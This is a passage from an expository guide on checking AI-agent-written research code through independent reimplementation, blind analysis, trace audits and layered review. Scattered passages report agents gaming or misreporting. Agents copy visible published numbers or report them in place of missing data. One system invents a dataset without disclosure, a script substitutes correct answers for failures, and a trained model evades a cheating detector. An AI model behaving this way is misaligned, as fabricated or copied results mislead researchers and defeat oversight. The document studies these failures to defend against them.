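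In the AdamW example, the auditor could confirm the code version, settings, data and all eight accuracies even if the function named `AdamW` added the decay to the gradient. The recomputed average would be correct, but the accuracies would come from the wrong optimizer.

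## Having the method implemented again independently

In an *independent reimplementation*, a second author, either a person or another agent, writes the program again from the specification alone. If the original function named `AdamW` wrongly adds the decay to the gradient, the second author, not having seen that function, may well write the update correctly, and the two programs will then give different results.

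The second author gets the specification, the data and the required input and output formats, but not the first program, its tests, the first author's notes or the expected result. Once both programs are finished, the team runs them on the same inputs and compares them stage by stage, as in differential testing. Neither program is a trusted reference, so a disagreement shows only that something needs explaining.

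Someone then has to trace each disagreement to its cause. Suppose both programs run the one-step optimizer test with a gradient of 0.1, and the first gives 0.90 and the second 0.89. The first is wrong because it used an L2 penalty, while the specification requires the decay to act directly on the weights. If the programs gave 0.80 and 0.89 instead, both would be applying the decay directly, but only the second would be multiplying it by the learning rate. If the specification doesn't settle whether to multiply, the specification is at fault, and the person responsible for the research has to choose a reading and rewrite the clause.

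Neither author should see the other's answer at this stage. An agent that knows the other program gives 0.89 can keep editing its own until it gives 0.89 too. It's better to tell both authors which clause and input are in dispute and ask them to check their work.

### What agreement is worth

Two programs can agree because both are right or because both contain the same mistake. Let $f$ be the chance that the second program agrees with the first if the first implements the intended method, and $s$ the chance that it agrees if the first does not. Agreement multiplies the odds that the first program is correct by $f/s$. If $f = 0.8$ and the second program would rarely repeat the first's mistake, say $s = 0.02$, that factor is 40. If it would repeat the mistake half the time, so that $s = 0.5$, the factor is only 1.6.

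Keeping the authors apart doesn't guarantee a small $s$. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input $x$. Two authors who never communicate will both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

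The first term on the right is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. If programs fail 40 percent of the time on the hardest 1 percent of inputs and never on the rest, each program fails on 0.4 percent of inputs. Two programs with independent failures would then fail together on 0.0016 percent of inputs, but the true rate is 0.16 percent, which is 100 times as high.

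When separately written programs fail on the same case, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. Comparing the programs won't reveal the failure if they also give the same wrong output, which is likely when the output is a yes or no. When the output is a decimal number, two different mistakes will usually give different wrong answers, so the team will know there is a problem.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

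Most of the evidence on common-mode failure comes from *N-version programming*, in which engineers run several separately written versions of a program in parallel and take the majority answer. A related design on the Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of the wings and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Reliability estimates for such systems depended on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

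Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, and an earlier project had helped remove its ambiguities. The students could not discuss the work with each other, but if one student's question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer.

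Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, since a single set might have filtered out the mistakes that many students shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program they trusted.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. The students also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's argument.

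Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work, which tested only whether failures are statistically independent. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined the faults in the same programs. Most of the joint failures came from a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in particular geometric calculations.

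### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent tools, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

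The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. To work out how often they should fail together by chance, let $p_i$ be the share of the $T$ inputs on which program $i$ fails. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j),$$

and the expected number of inputs on which at least two fail is

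$$\mu = T\,(1 - P_0 - P_1).$$

For example, if three programs each fail on 20 of 1,000 inputs, then $P_0 = 0.98^3 \approx 0.9412$ and $P_1 = 3 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^2 \approx 0.0576$, so two or more should fail together on about 1.2 inputs. If two or more failed together on 15, the programs would almost certainly share a fault.

| Programs | Number | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
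|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

The total of 429 is 29 standard deviations above the expected number. The number 419 repeats in the table because nearly all the joint failures came from one mistake. The counts Ron and colleagues report imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

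The mistake concerns two of the fifteen launch conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, a program with this mistake will report that the points don't fit.

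Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to places where the specification is "particularly hard or ambiguous". The circle clauses are better described as hard, since the text has a single correct reading that many agents got wrong. The researchers did find an ambiguity in two other conditions, where an agent could measure an angle in either of two ways. These are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers once the program rounds its comparisons. However, the Rust programs failed only on the circle conditions, so the circle mistake accounts for 419 of the 429 joint failures, and ambiguity can explain at most ten.

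#### Voting and comparing

Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible trios of programs, taking the majority answer from each trio. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for trios. About 68 percent of trios never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures and trios about 123, calculated from the reported counts. Voting can't correct the circle mistake if two of the three programs make it.

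A team checking research code would investigate a disagreement instead of taking a vote, so it needs to know how often a second program would expose a mistake in the first. If the first program has the circle mistake and the team picks the second at random from the other 47, there is a 36 percent chance that the second has it too, because 17 of them do. The two programs would then agree on the wrong answer whenever the mistake affects the result.

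The team also needs to test enough inputs. A mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million has only an 8 percent chance of showing up in 200 random tests, which is how so many faulty programs passed the acceptance test. With 10,000 tests, the chance is over 98 percent. Picking inputs near the hard cases, such as three points almost in a line, would find the mistake with far fewer tests.

This is one short program with one specification, and each agent wrote it only once per language. The choice of agent clearly mattered, though, as none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

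### Does a different model or language help?

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, in response to three styles of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs.

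If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests, independence predicts $E = F_iF_j/T$ shared failures. They measured how far the observed number $O$ was from this in standard deviations:

$$Z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad V = \frac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}.$$

If two programs each fail four of ten tests, they would be expected to share 1.6 failures by chance. If they fail the same four, $Z$ is 3. Across all the pairs, $Z$ averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, so the programs' failures coincided most strongly where the problem was hardest.

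Using different models helped most. The next table shows the improvement from having three programs vote, as a share of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

| Feature | Same for all three programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Even the mixed groups got less than half of the possible benefit. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, and no combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 98 percent. Programs that failed in different ways didn't always contain different mistakes. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on the same flawed shortcut.

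Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the strongest models, and the stronger models they did test tended to share fewer failures with the others. But contest problems are short and precisely worded, whereas a paper that leaves details open gives two implementers more chances to make the same wrong guess.

It makes sense to have a strong model from a different company write the reimplementation. Changing the language is less useful, since the interceptor programs had the same 419 failures in all three languages. Changing the library may be more useful, because two programs that both call PyTorch's `AdamW` will inherit the same weight decay convention, and comparing them can't reveal it.

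### Disagreement among working scientific programs

Programs that companies rely on every day can give very different results from the same data. In the early 1990s, Hatton and Roberts ran the same seismic data through nine commercial packages used in the search for oil and gas. Competing companies had written the packages in secret from each other, but many of the steps followed the same published mathematics. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting (Hatton, 1997, *The T-Experiments*).

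At the first checkpoint, which involved almost no calculation, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 percent, apart from subtle errors in two of them. By the end, they agreed to only one significant figure, down from six. Some packages had also shifted the data by one or two time steps, a typical result of miscounting positions in a list. The researchers corrected for these shifts before measuring the remaining disagreement.

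It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021) reproduces the abstract of the original 1994 paper. The abstract reports that disagreement grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code, and describes the differences as nonrandom, which rounding alone can't easily explain. All nine companies had quality procedures and test data. The checkpoints after each step could show which steps were at fault, which a comparison of final outputs couldn't have done.

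The best-known attempt in machine learning to reimplement methods from papers alone is Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Raff tried to implement 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64 percent. Success was much more likely when the authors answered questions by email. The agents in RECLAIM had a success rate of about 10 percent on papers without released code, although the two studies used different papers and different standards of success. Raff's result is a reason not to read too much into a failed reimplementation, since even an experienced researcher failed on more than a third of the papers.

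Drug companies use a similar procedure, called double programming, for the results of clinical trials. One programmer writes the code for a dataset or table, a second writes it again from the analysis plan, and software compares the two outputs cell by cell. This is a good way to catch one person's slip, but it can't catch a wrong definition in the plan, because both programmers will implement it. Colleagues who share training and library code may also make the same mistakes. A second programmer who can see the first one's output may be tempted to edit the code until the outputs match. Few published studies measure how many errors get past double programming, so the experiments on the interceptor program are probably the best guide to what it misses.

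### Hiding the expected result

A second author who knows the target result can tune towards it, even without meaning to. People look for bugs when a number seems wrong and stop when it seems right, so they are more likely to fix mistakes that move the result away from the target than mistakes that move it closer.

Physicists have long dealt with this problem through *blind analysis*, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it. For example, in the muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a particle similar to the electron, two people outside the collaboration kept the exact frequency of the experiment's clock secret. Several teams analysed the data separately, but none of them could convert their answers into the final value until the collaboration had finished the analysis and agreed to reveal the frequency.

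*Read the Paper, Write the Code* applies the same idea to agents. It tests them on 48 papers in economics and political science whose results people had already reproduced with the original code. A language model first describes each paper's methods without giving the results. It also turns each results table into a template that keeps the row and column labels but leaves every number and significance marker blank. A separate agent gets only the description, the templates and the data, and has to write code that fills in the blanks.

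Keeping the new implementation independent takes more than telling agents not to look at the results. In early versions of the system, agents that had access to the results often copied them. The final version confines each agent to its own folder, scans the record for forbidden files and websites, and checks for numbers that the agent typed in instead of calculating.

Depending on the agent, 75 to 91 percent of the coefficients it produced had the same sign as the published ones. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68 percent, only slightly worse than the weakest agent. More than 80 percent of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95 percent confidence interval, about twice the share that the strongest models matched exactly. All these figures exclude coefficients that the agent failed to produce.

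The researchers also tried a coarser description of the methods, in ordinary prose without the exact formula for each table column. On ten papers and two agents, this lowered the grade by about a third of a step on a scale from A to F, which is within the variation seen when the agents repeated the same task. The level of detail may therefore matter less than expected, though ten papers are too few to be sure.

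Omissions from the papers seem to have mattered more. In one case, the paper didn't explain the numbers its dataset used for political parties. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly chose 200. A language model identified causes for most of the discrepancies, most often gaps or errors in the papers. People checked 49 of its explanations and confirmed 33, so the exact share due to each cause is uncertain.

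The same agent could also produce different results from one run to the next. When two agents repeated 20 papers, the results differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25 to 32 percent of the comparisons between runs. A team that commissions only one reimplementation can't tell whether a disagreement is typical. Having the second agent implement the method two or three times would show which clauses of the description it interprets differently between runs.

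The RECLAIM agents that rebuilt methods successfully often used a number in the paper to check a component, so hiding every number makes such checks impossible. A reasonable compromise is to give the second author the baseline's score and withhold the new method's result. If the reimplemented baseline scores far from the given number, the author can find the problem without learning what the new method should achieve.

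### Pressure to confirm

*Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, tested what happens when agents can see the published results and have a reason to match them. The concern is what social scientists call a specification search, which means trying one statistical model after another until the result looks right. For instance, if the code gives an effect of 0.12 and the paper reports 0.18, an agent could change the control variables or drop part of the sample until it gets 0.18.

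The agents had the original code and data for 54 papers, so this tested rerunning code, not reimplementing it. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report that. In a second condition, the agents also had the paper. In a third, they had the paper and instructions to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones.

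| Condition | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| With the paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90% |
| With the paper and the prompt | 94.1% | 70% | 80.2% | 60% |

When Claude Code could see the paper, it often took a number from it on the impossible tasks instead of reporting that the data were missing. Adding the prompt did not make this worse. Codex rarely did this until it was given the prompt. These percentages come from ten tasks repeated three times, so a few different answers could change them noticeably. The study's text also gives 74.1 percent for Codex on all tasks in the third condition, while its chart gives 80.2 percent.

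Alizadeh and colleagues' accuracy figures show that an agent with access to the published numbers may report them without having calculated anything. That is reason enough to withhold the numbers from an agent doing a reimplementation, and to ask what its code produces instead of asking it to confirm them. The figures don't establish their conclusion that subtle prompts can push agents into a specification search, because they count wrong answers and not how many models an agent tried.

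### When the model has already read the paper

Hiding the results from an agent doesn't help if the underlying model memorized them in training. The available tests suggest that memorization wasn't the main reason the agents succeeded. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* compares five papers from before the models' training cutoff with five from after it and finds no significant difference. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code did about as well on papers published after its cutoff (96.2 percent) as on earlier ones (93.3 percent). When they asked it to identify the papers from anonymized code and data, it got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for only 11 percent.

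Neither comparison can rule out that the model memorized particular papers, and a model might remember a result without being able to name its source. Memorized code is also a problem for independent reimplementation, because two agents that have never seen each other's work may both have learned from the same popular implementation and may both reproduce its bugs.

As with hidden tests, the best protection is to compare the programs on something the paper doesn't report, where a memorized number is useless. The comparison won't catch a bug that both agents learned from the same code, so the team should still read the clauses that matter most.

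### What a flagged discrepancy means

The largest study of this kind, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), applied a language model to 4,452 packages of code and data from five leading economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 percent).

A flag means that the workflow found a difference between a published value and the one it calculated from the package, so the 78 percent of articles that were flagged aren't necessarily wrong. The cause could be a real coding error, but it could also be a typing mistake, a newer version of some software, a missing file or an error by the workflow itself. One difference, however minor, is enough to flag an article. If each article contained 200 numbers and each number had an independent 0.75 percent chance of a discrepancy,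 about 78 percent of articles would be flagged even though more than 99 percent of the numbers matched.

Studies that check fewer numbers report much more agreement. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used AI to rerun up to three main calculations from each of 92 studies and succeeded with 87 percent. The failures came from incomplete materials.

Schwartz and colleagues also had the model rewrite calculations. In 1,535 articles, it found a more efficient way to program the same calculation, and in 1,324 it found a better mathematical approach, such as an exact formula in place of an approximation. These changes made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, with similar or better accuracy.

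A rewritten calculation partly checks the original, because a numerical error in either is less likely if two different algorithms give the same answer. But the model had access to the authors' code and published results, so this isn't an independent reimplementation. If the original code dropped the wrong people from a survey, a faster version based on it would probably drop them too.

Someone needs to trace each flag to the code, the data or the text, just as they would a disagreement between two programs. Human teams have done this on a smaller scale. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) covers 110 papers in economics and political science. The teams could fully reproduce more than 85 percent of the results from the authors' materials, but they found coding errors in about 25 percent of the studies.

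## What each check catches and how to combine them

Line-by-line review, behavioural testing, trace audits and independent reimplementation draw on different evidence, so each can catch faults that another misses. The table rates them against six faults, assuming a competent checker who has the specification. M marks a rating supported by a measurement, and R marks one based only on reasoning about how the check works.

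| Fault | Line-by-line review | Behavioural testing | Trace audit | Independent reimplementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | Partial, M | Good, R | Poor, R | Partial, M |
| Inert component | Partial, R | Good, M | Partial, R | Partial, R |
| Reduced data | Partial, R | Poor, R | Good, R | Partial, R |
| Copied number | Partial, R | Partial, R | Good, M | Poor, R |
| Wrong evaluation split | Good, M | Partial, R | Good, M | Partial, R |
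| Ambiguous specification | Partial, M | Poor, R | Poor, R | Good, M |

Reviewers often miss a wrong formula, even when they have the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych's best models found 47 percent of the real discrepancies the pair had collected, and the later system Dude found 80 percent. A test with a hand-calculated answer should catch the error if its input gives different results for the right and wrong formulas, as the small negative gradient does for AdamW. A trace is little help because it accurately records the wrong formula. A second author may get the formula right but may also repeat the mistake. When coding agents wrote the missile interceptor program, 18 of the 48 accepted programs had the same circle mistake.

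An inert component looks finished in the code, so a reviewer will notice the fault only by following the calls from the script that produced the result. A tester can switch the component off and see if the outputs change. The closest measurement comes from the loan simulators, some of which read an input and then ignored it. Targeted tests cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 207 to 5. A trace may show that a setting disabled the component, but not that the component ran and had no effect. Reimplementation works if the team compares intermediate outputs, because final scores can agree even when the component is inert, as they nearly did with and without LayerNorm Scaling.

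Row counts and file hashes in the trace are the best evidence that a run used less data than it should have. A reviewer reading the code can find a line that samples the dataset, but not a file that someone shortened beforehand. Component tests don't detect missing data because they use small inputs. A second program run on the full data may get a score too close to the first to raise suspicion. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes an AI research system that, to save time, used only a subset of its benchmark in one run and invented a dataset in another. Neither resulting paper disclosed this.

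The auditor checks for a copied number by looking for the run that produced it. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues required both their matching program and a language model to accept a number, only 1 of 35 unsupported numbers got through. A reviewer can spot a stored answer in the code, and a tester can expose one by changing the input, but neither will catch a number that the agent typed straight into its report. Reimplementation is a poor check for copying because a correct second program will reproduce a number copied from a correct paper.

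Luo and colleagues also tested for errors in evaluation splits. A language model given the paper, code and logs flagged 83 percent of projects in which test data had leaked into training, and 22 percent of those without a leak. Because the model had both the code and the logs, this result supports combining line-by-line review with a trace audit more than using either one alone. Training on shuffled labels can reveal leaked test answers, but it won't reveal that a program reports validation accuracy as test accuracy. A second author who makes the split from the specification may expose an error in the split, but one who receives the same badly split files will repeat it.

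Independent reimplementation is the best way to find an ambiguous specification, because two implementers may read the same clause differently. It fails when both make the same guess. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) traced most of its agents' errors to underspecified methods in the papers. A reviewer can notice that a clause leaves something open, though models were worst at finding steps that the paper omitted. A tester must choose one reading to calculate the expected answer, and a trace records the agent's choice but doesn't show that another was possible.

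### How detection rates combine

Suppose a code review catches 47 percent of serious drift and a trace audit catches 60 percent. If their misses are independent, together they miss

$$(1-0.47)(1-0.60) \approx 0.21.$$

If the review misses everything that the audit misses, the two together still miss 40 percent, the same as the audit alone.

Let $\pi$ be the chance of serious drift before any check, and $m$ the share of drifted programs that pass. If faithful code always passes, the chance of serious drift after a clean result is

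$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}.$$

| Result | Drift missed | Starting chance of 17% | Starting chance of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 17% | 40% |
| Clean code review | 53% | 10% | 26% |
| Clean review and audit, independent misses | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| Clean review and audit, complete overlap | 40% | 7% | 21% |

These inputs are illustrative. They come from different studies, and nobody has measured all these rates on the same programs. The 47 percent comes from SciCoQA. The 60 percent is a round number within the 33 to 73 percent range that Li and colleagues measured for finding cheating commands. The 17 percent is the share of Yu and colleagues' runs (5 of 30) labelled as having a missing or replaced method, and the 40 percent also includes runs with changed protocols or reversed conclusions.

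Different checks probably miss some, but not all, of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers, some of them versions of the same model. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all eleven together caught 93. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 if their misses had been independent, and only 71 if the others had caught nothing that the best reviewer missed.

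All seven errors that every reviewer missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so money is probably better spent on a different model than on a repeat run. These were errors in papers, not code, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

### When checkers can open the code

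Several studies have compared checks on the same work. Luo and colleagues built 200 research projects for each of four faults, including data leakage and selective reporting. Half the projects in each set had the fault. A language model given only the finished paper flagged 47 percent of faulty projects and 44 percent of sound ones, barely better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78 percent of faulty projects and 30 percent of sound ones.

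That is a large improvement, but if one project in six were faulty, about two-thirds of the flags would still be false. Luo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current models may do better.

Reviewing only the manuscript can also favour less reliable work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10 and Codex's 4.93. When AI reviewers could also open the code and logs, the averages fell to about 4.60 and 4.51. When Zhang and colleagues checked the papers themselves, they found mismatches with the underlying files in 31 percent of Claude Code's papers, 5 percent of Codex's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's.

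*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the largest study of this kind, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the revisions disclosed the limitation. After an objection, the odds that a draft was still broken were therefore only 1.1 times as high as before.

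Running the code made the referees' criticisms much more useful. An editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data submitted with the studies. Testing overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 supposedly minor ones. The scripts tested only problems that a referee had already raised, so these figures aren't detection rates.

Reading the code was useful too. When the referees were unavailable, an agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious gap between the code and the claims in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. According to Maier's title, agents are reliable checkers "When They Run the Code", but this editor found the problems by reading it. The clearest contrast in Maier's account is between checkers that could open the code and those that saw only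 the text.

Auditors also need evidence beyond the trace. In a test described in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged 40 traces, some containing cheating, from the task description, the agent's actions and the outcome. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65 percent of the cheating and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs. Auditors should therefore get the scoring program and the host system's records, which can show whether an attempted cheat affected the score.

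People shouldn't leave all the checking to a model. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to assess social science results. Teams with an AI assistant beat AI-led teams but did not beat teams without AI.

### An order of work

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. The specification and the trace also have to come early because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

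1. **Fix the specification before the run.** This can be slow, since PaperBench's detailed rubrics took several weeks per paper. A team with one reproduction can start with the clauses that its conclusion depends on.

2. **Preserve the trace.** The software that runs the agent can save commands, settings and outputs automatically, so the main costs are setup and storage. The team should check that the recording works before starting a long run.

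3. **Test the components.** *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a test that the researchers have read and trust for every function whose correctness supports a scientific claim. A test of one optimizer step takes a fraction of a second and can prevent days of training with the wrong method.

4. **Review the consequential lines.** The model fees are small. Litvak's best reviewer cost about $0.30 per paper, while the commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50 and caught fewer errors, though it found some that the others missed. The agents' journal in Maier's account paid $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, or less than four cents each. These reviewers mostly read papers, so reviewing a large repository will cost more, and a person still has to check the flags.

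5. **Reimplement the method if a wrong conclusion would be costly.** Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 per paper on agents that did everything from choosing an idea to writing up the results, which took 4 to 13 hours on average, depending on the agent. A second implementation of a small study may therefore be cheap. Retraining a large model isn't, and neither is a researcher's time spent tracing disagreements.

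Review takes less work when authors state which code produces each figure or table. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), checking agents use these statements to find the relevant code and plan how to run it. When an agent raises an issue, authors can correct the code or explain what the agent misunderstood, and human reviewers decide when to close the issue.

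Some teams may want to start with a check that takes less work than a full reimplementation. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a reviewer from another model family rerun each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. The rerun can catch a reported number that the saved code doesn't produce, but it will usually repeat a mistake in the method.

### Matching the checks to the consequences

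NASA has long checked software more rigorously when the consequences of failure are more serious. In *independent verification and validation* (IV&V), a separate team checks that the software meets its requirements and that the requirements suit the mission. NASA opened an IV&V facility in West Virginia in 1993, following recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

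NASA asks for three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the IV&V team forms its own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means it chooses what to examine, and financial independence means the developers don't control its budget. A reviewing agent that the coding agent starts, instructs and can dismiss has none of these. A model from another company may improve technical independence, but someone outside the project should still decide what the model checks.

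NASA reserves independent verification and validation (IV&V) mainly for its most critical missions, and it applies fewer requirements to research software than to software for crewed spacecraft. Even on a critical mission, the IV&V team concentrates on the parts of the software where a fault is most likely or would do the most harm.

Research teams can choose checks according to how a result will be used. For an exploratory plot, a specification, a saved trace and a few tests are usually enough. A published claim about a method also needs a line-by-line review. If a result will help decide whether to release a powerful model or change a medical treatment, people outside the project should commission an independent reimplementation.

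### Does checking cost more than the research saved?

Agents can produce work much faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents produced a large volume of notes, draft papers and proofs in weeks, on five topics in optimization and the physical sciences. The researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. If every agent-written project needs months of expert review, much of the time saved is lost.

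The time a check takes has to be weighed against the time lost to the mistakes it prevents. At the same illustrative rates, with a 17 percent starting chance of serious drift, a code review catches that drift in about 8 percent of projects. If the review takes one day, it is worth doing when undetected drift would waste more than about 13 days of work.

A one-day trace audit is worth less after a clean review. It catches drift in another 5 percent of projects if the two checks' misses are independent, and in only 2 percent if they overlap completely. To justify the audit, the drift would have to waste about 19 days in the first case and about 46 in the second. False alarms would raise all these break-even figures.

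The objection to full checking is therefore right for a quick result that a team will test again before using. The team can check the results it intends to rely on and treat the rest as leads. But if it lacks the resources to check a result it needs, part of the research still remains to be done.

### When a check becomes a training target

A check, like the judges in replication benchmarks, can become unreliable if developers train agents to pass it. *HackTrace* (2026) trained a model with a penalty based on a word-based cheating detector. The model learned to evade that detector, but a detector that used the model's internal activity kept working.

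The best response is to keep some checks out of training. Hidden inputs and independently recorded traces are good candidates because an agent can't pass them just by writing a more persuasive explanation. The same problem can arise within one project if an agent keeps revising its code until a reviewer stops objecting, so the final review should come from a reviewer whose comments the agent hasn't seen.

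### What to disclose

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for AI-generated research. That would be a big change, since most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed didn't release their seeds and traces. To let someone else repeat the checks as well as the experiment, a report should include:

- the specification, the date the team fixed it, and the reason for each later change or consequential choice
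- the full trace, including any runs that failed or that the team left out, with each reported number linked to the run behind it
- the tests and their tolerances, and whether the agent could see or edit them
- the reviewer's instructions, the files it could open, its verdict on each clause, and any flags that the team dismissed
- what the author of any reimplementation knew beforehand, and how the team resolved each disagreement
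- the checks that the team skipped

When the reviewer is an AI, the report should give the exact model version and the date of the review. Litvak included dates because providers can update a model without changing its name.

If the data are private, the team can still publish the row counts and a small artificial dataset that the code runs on. Outsiders could then repeat the component tests and the code review, but they would need the real data to verify the results.
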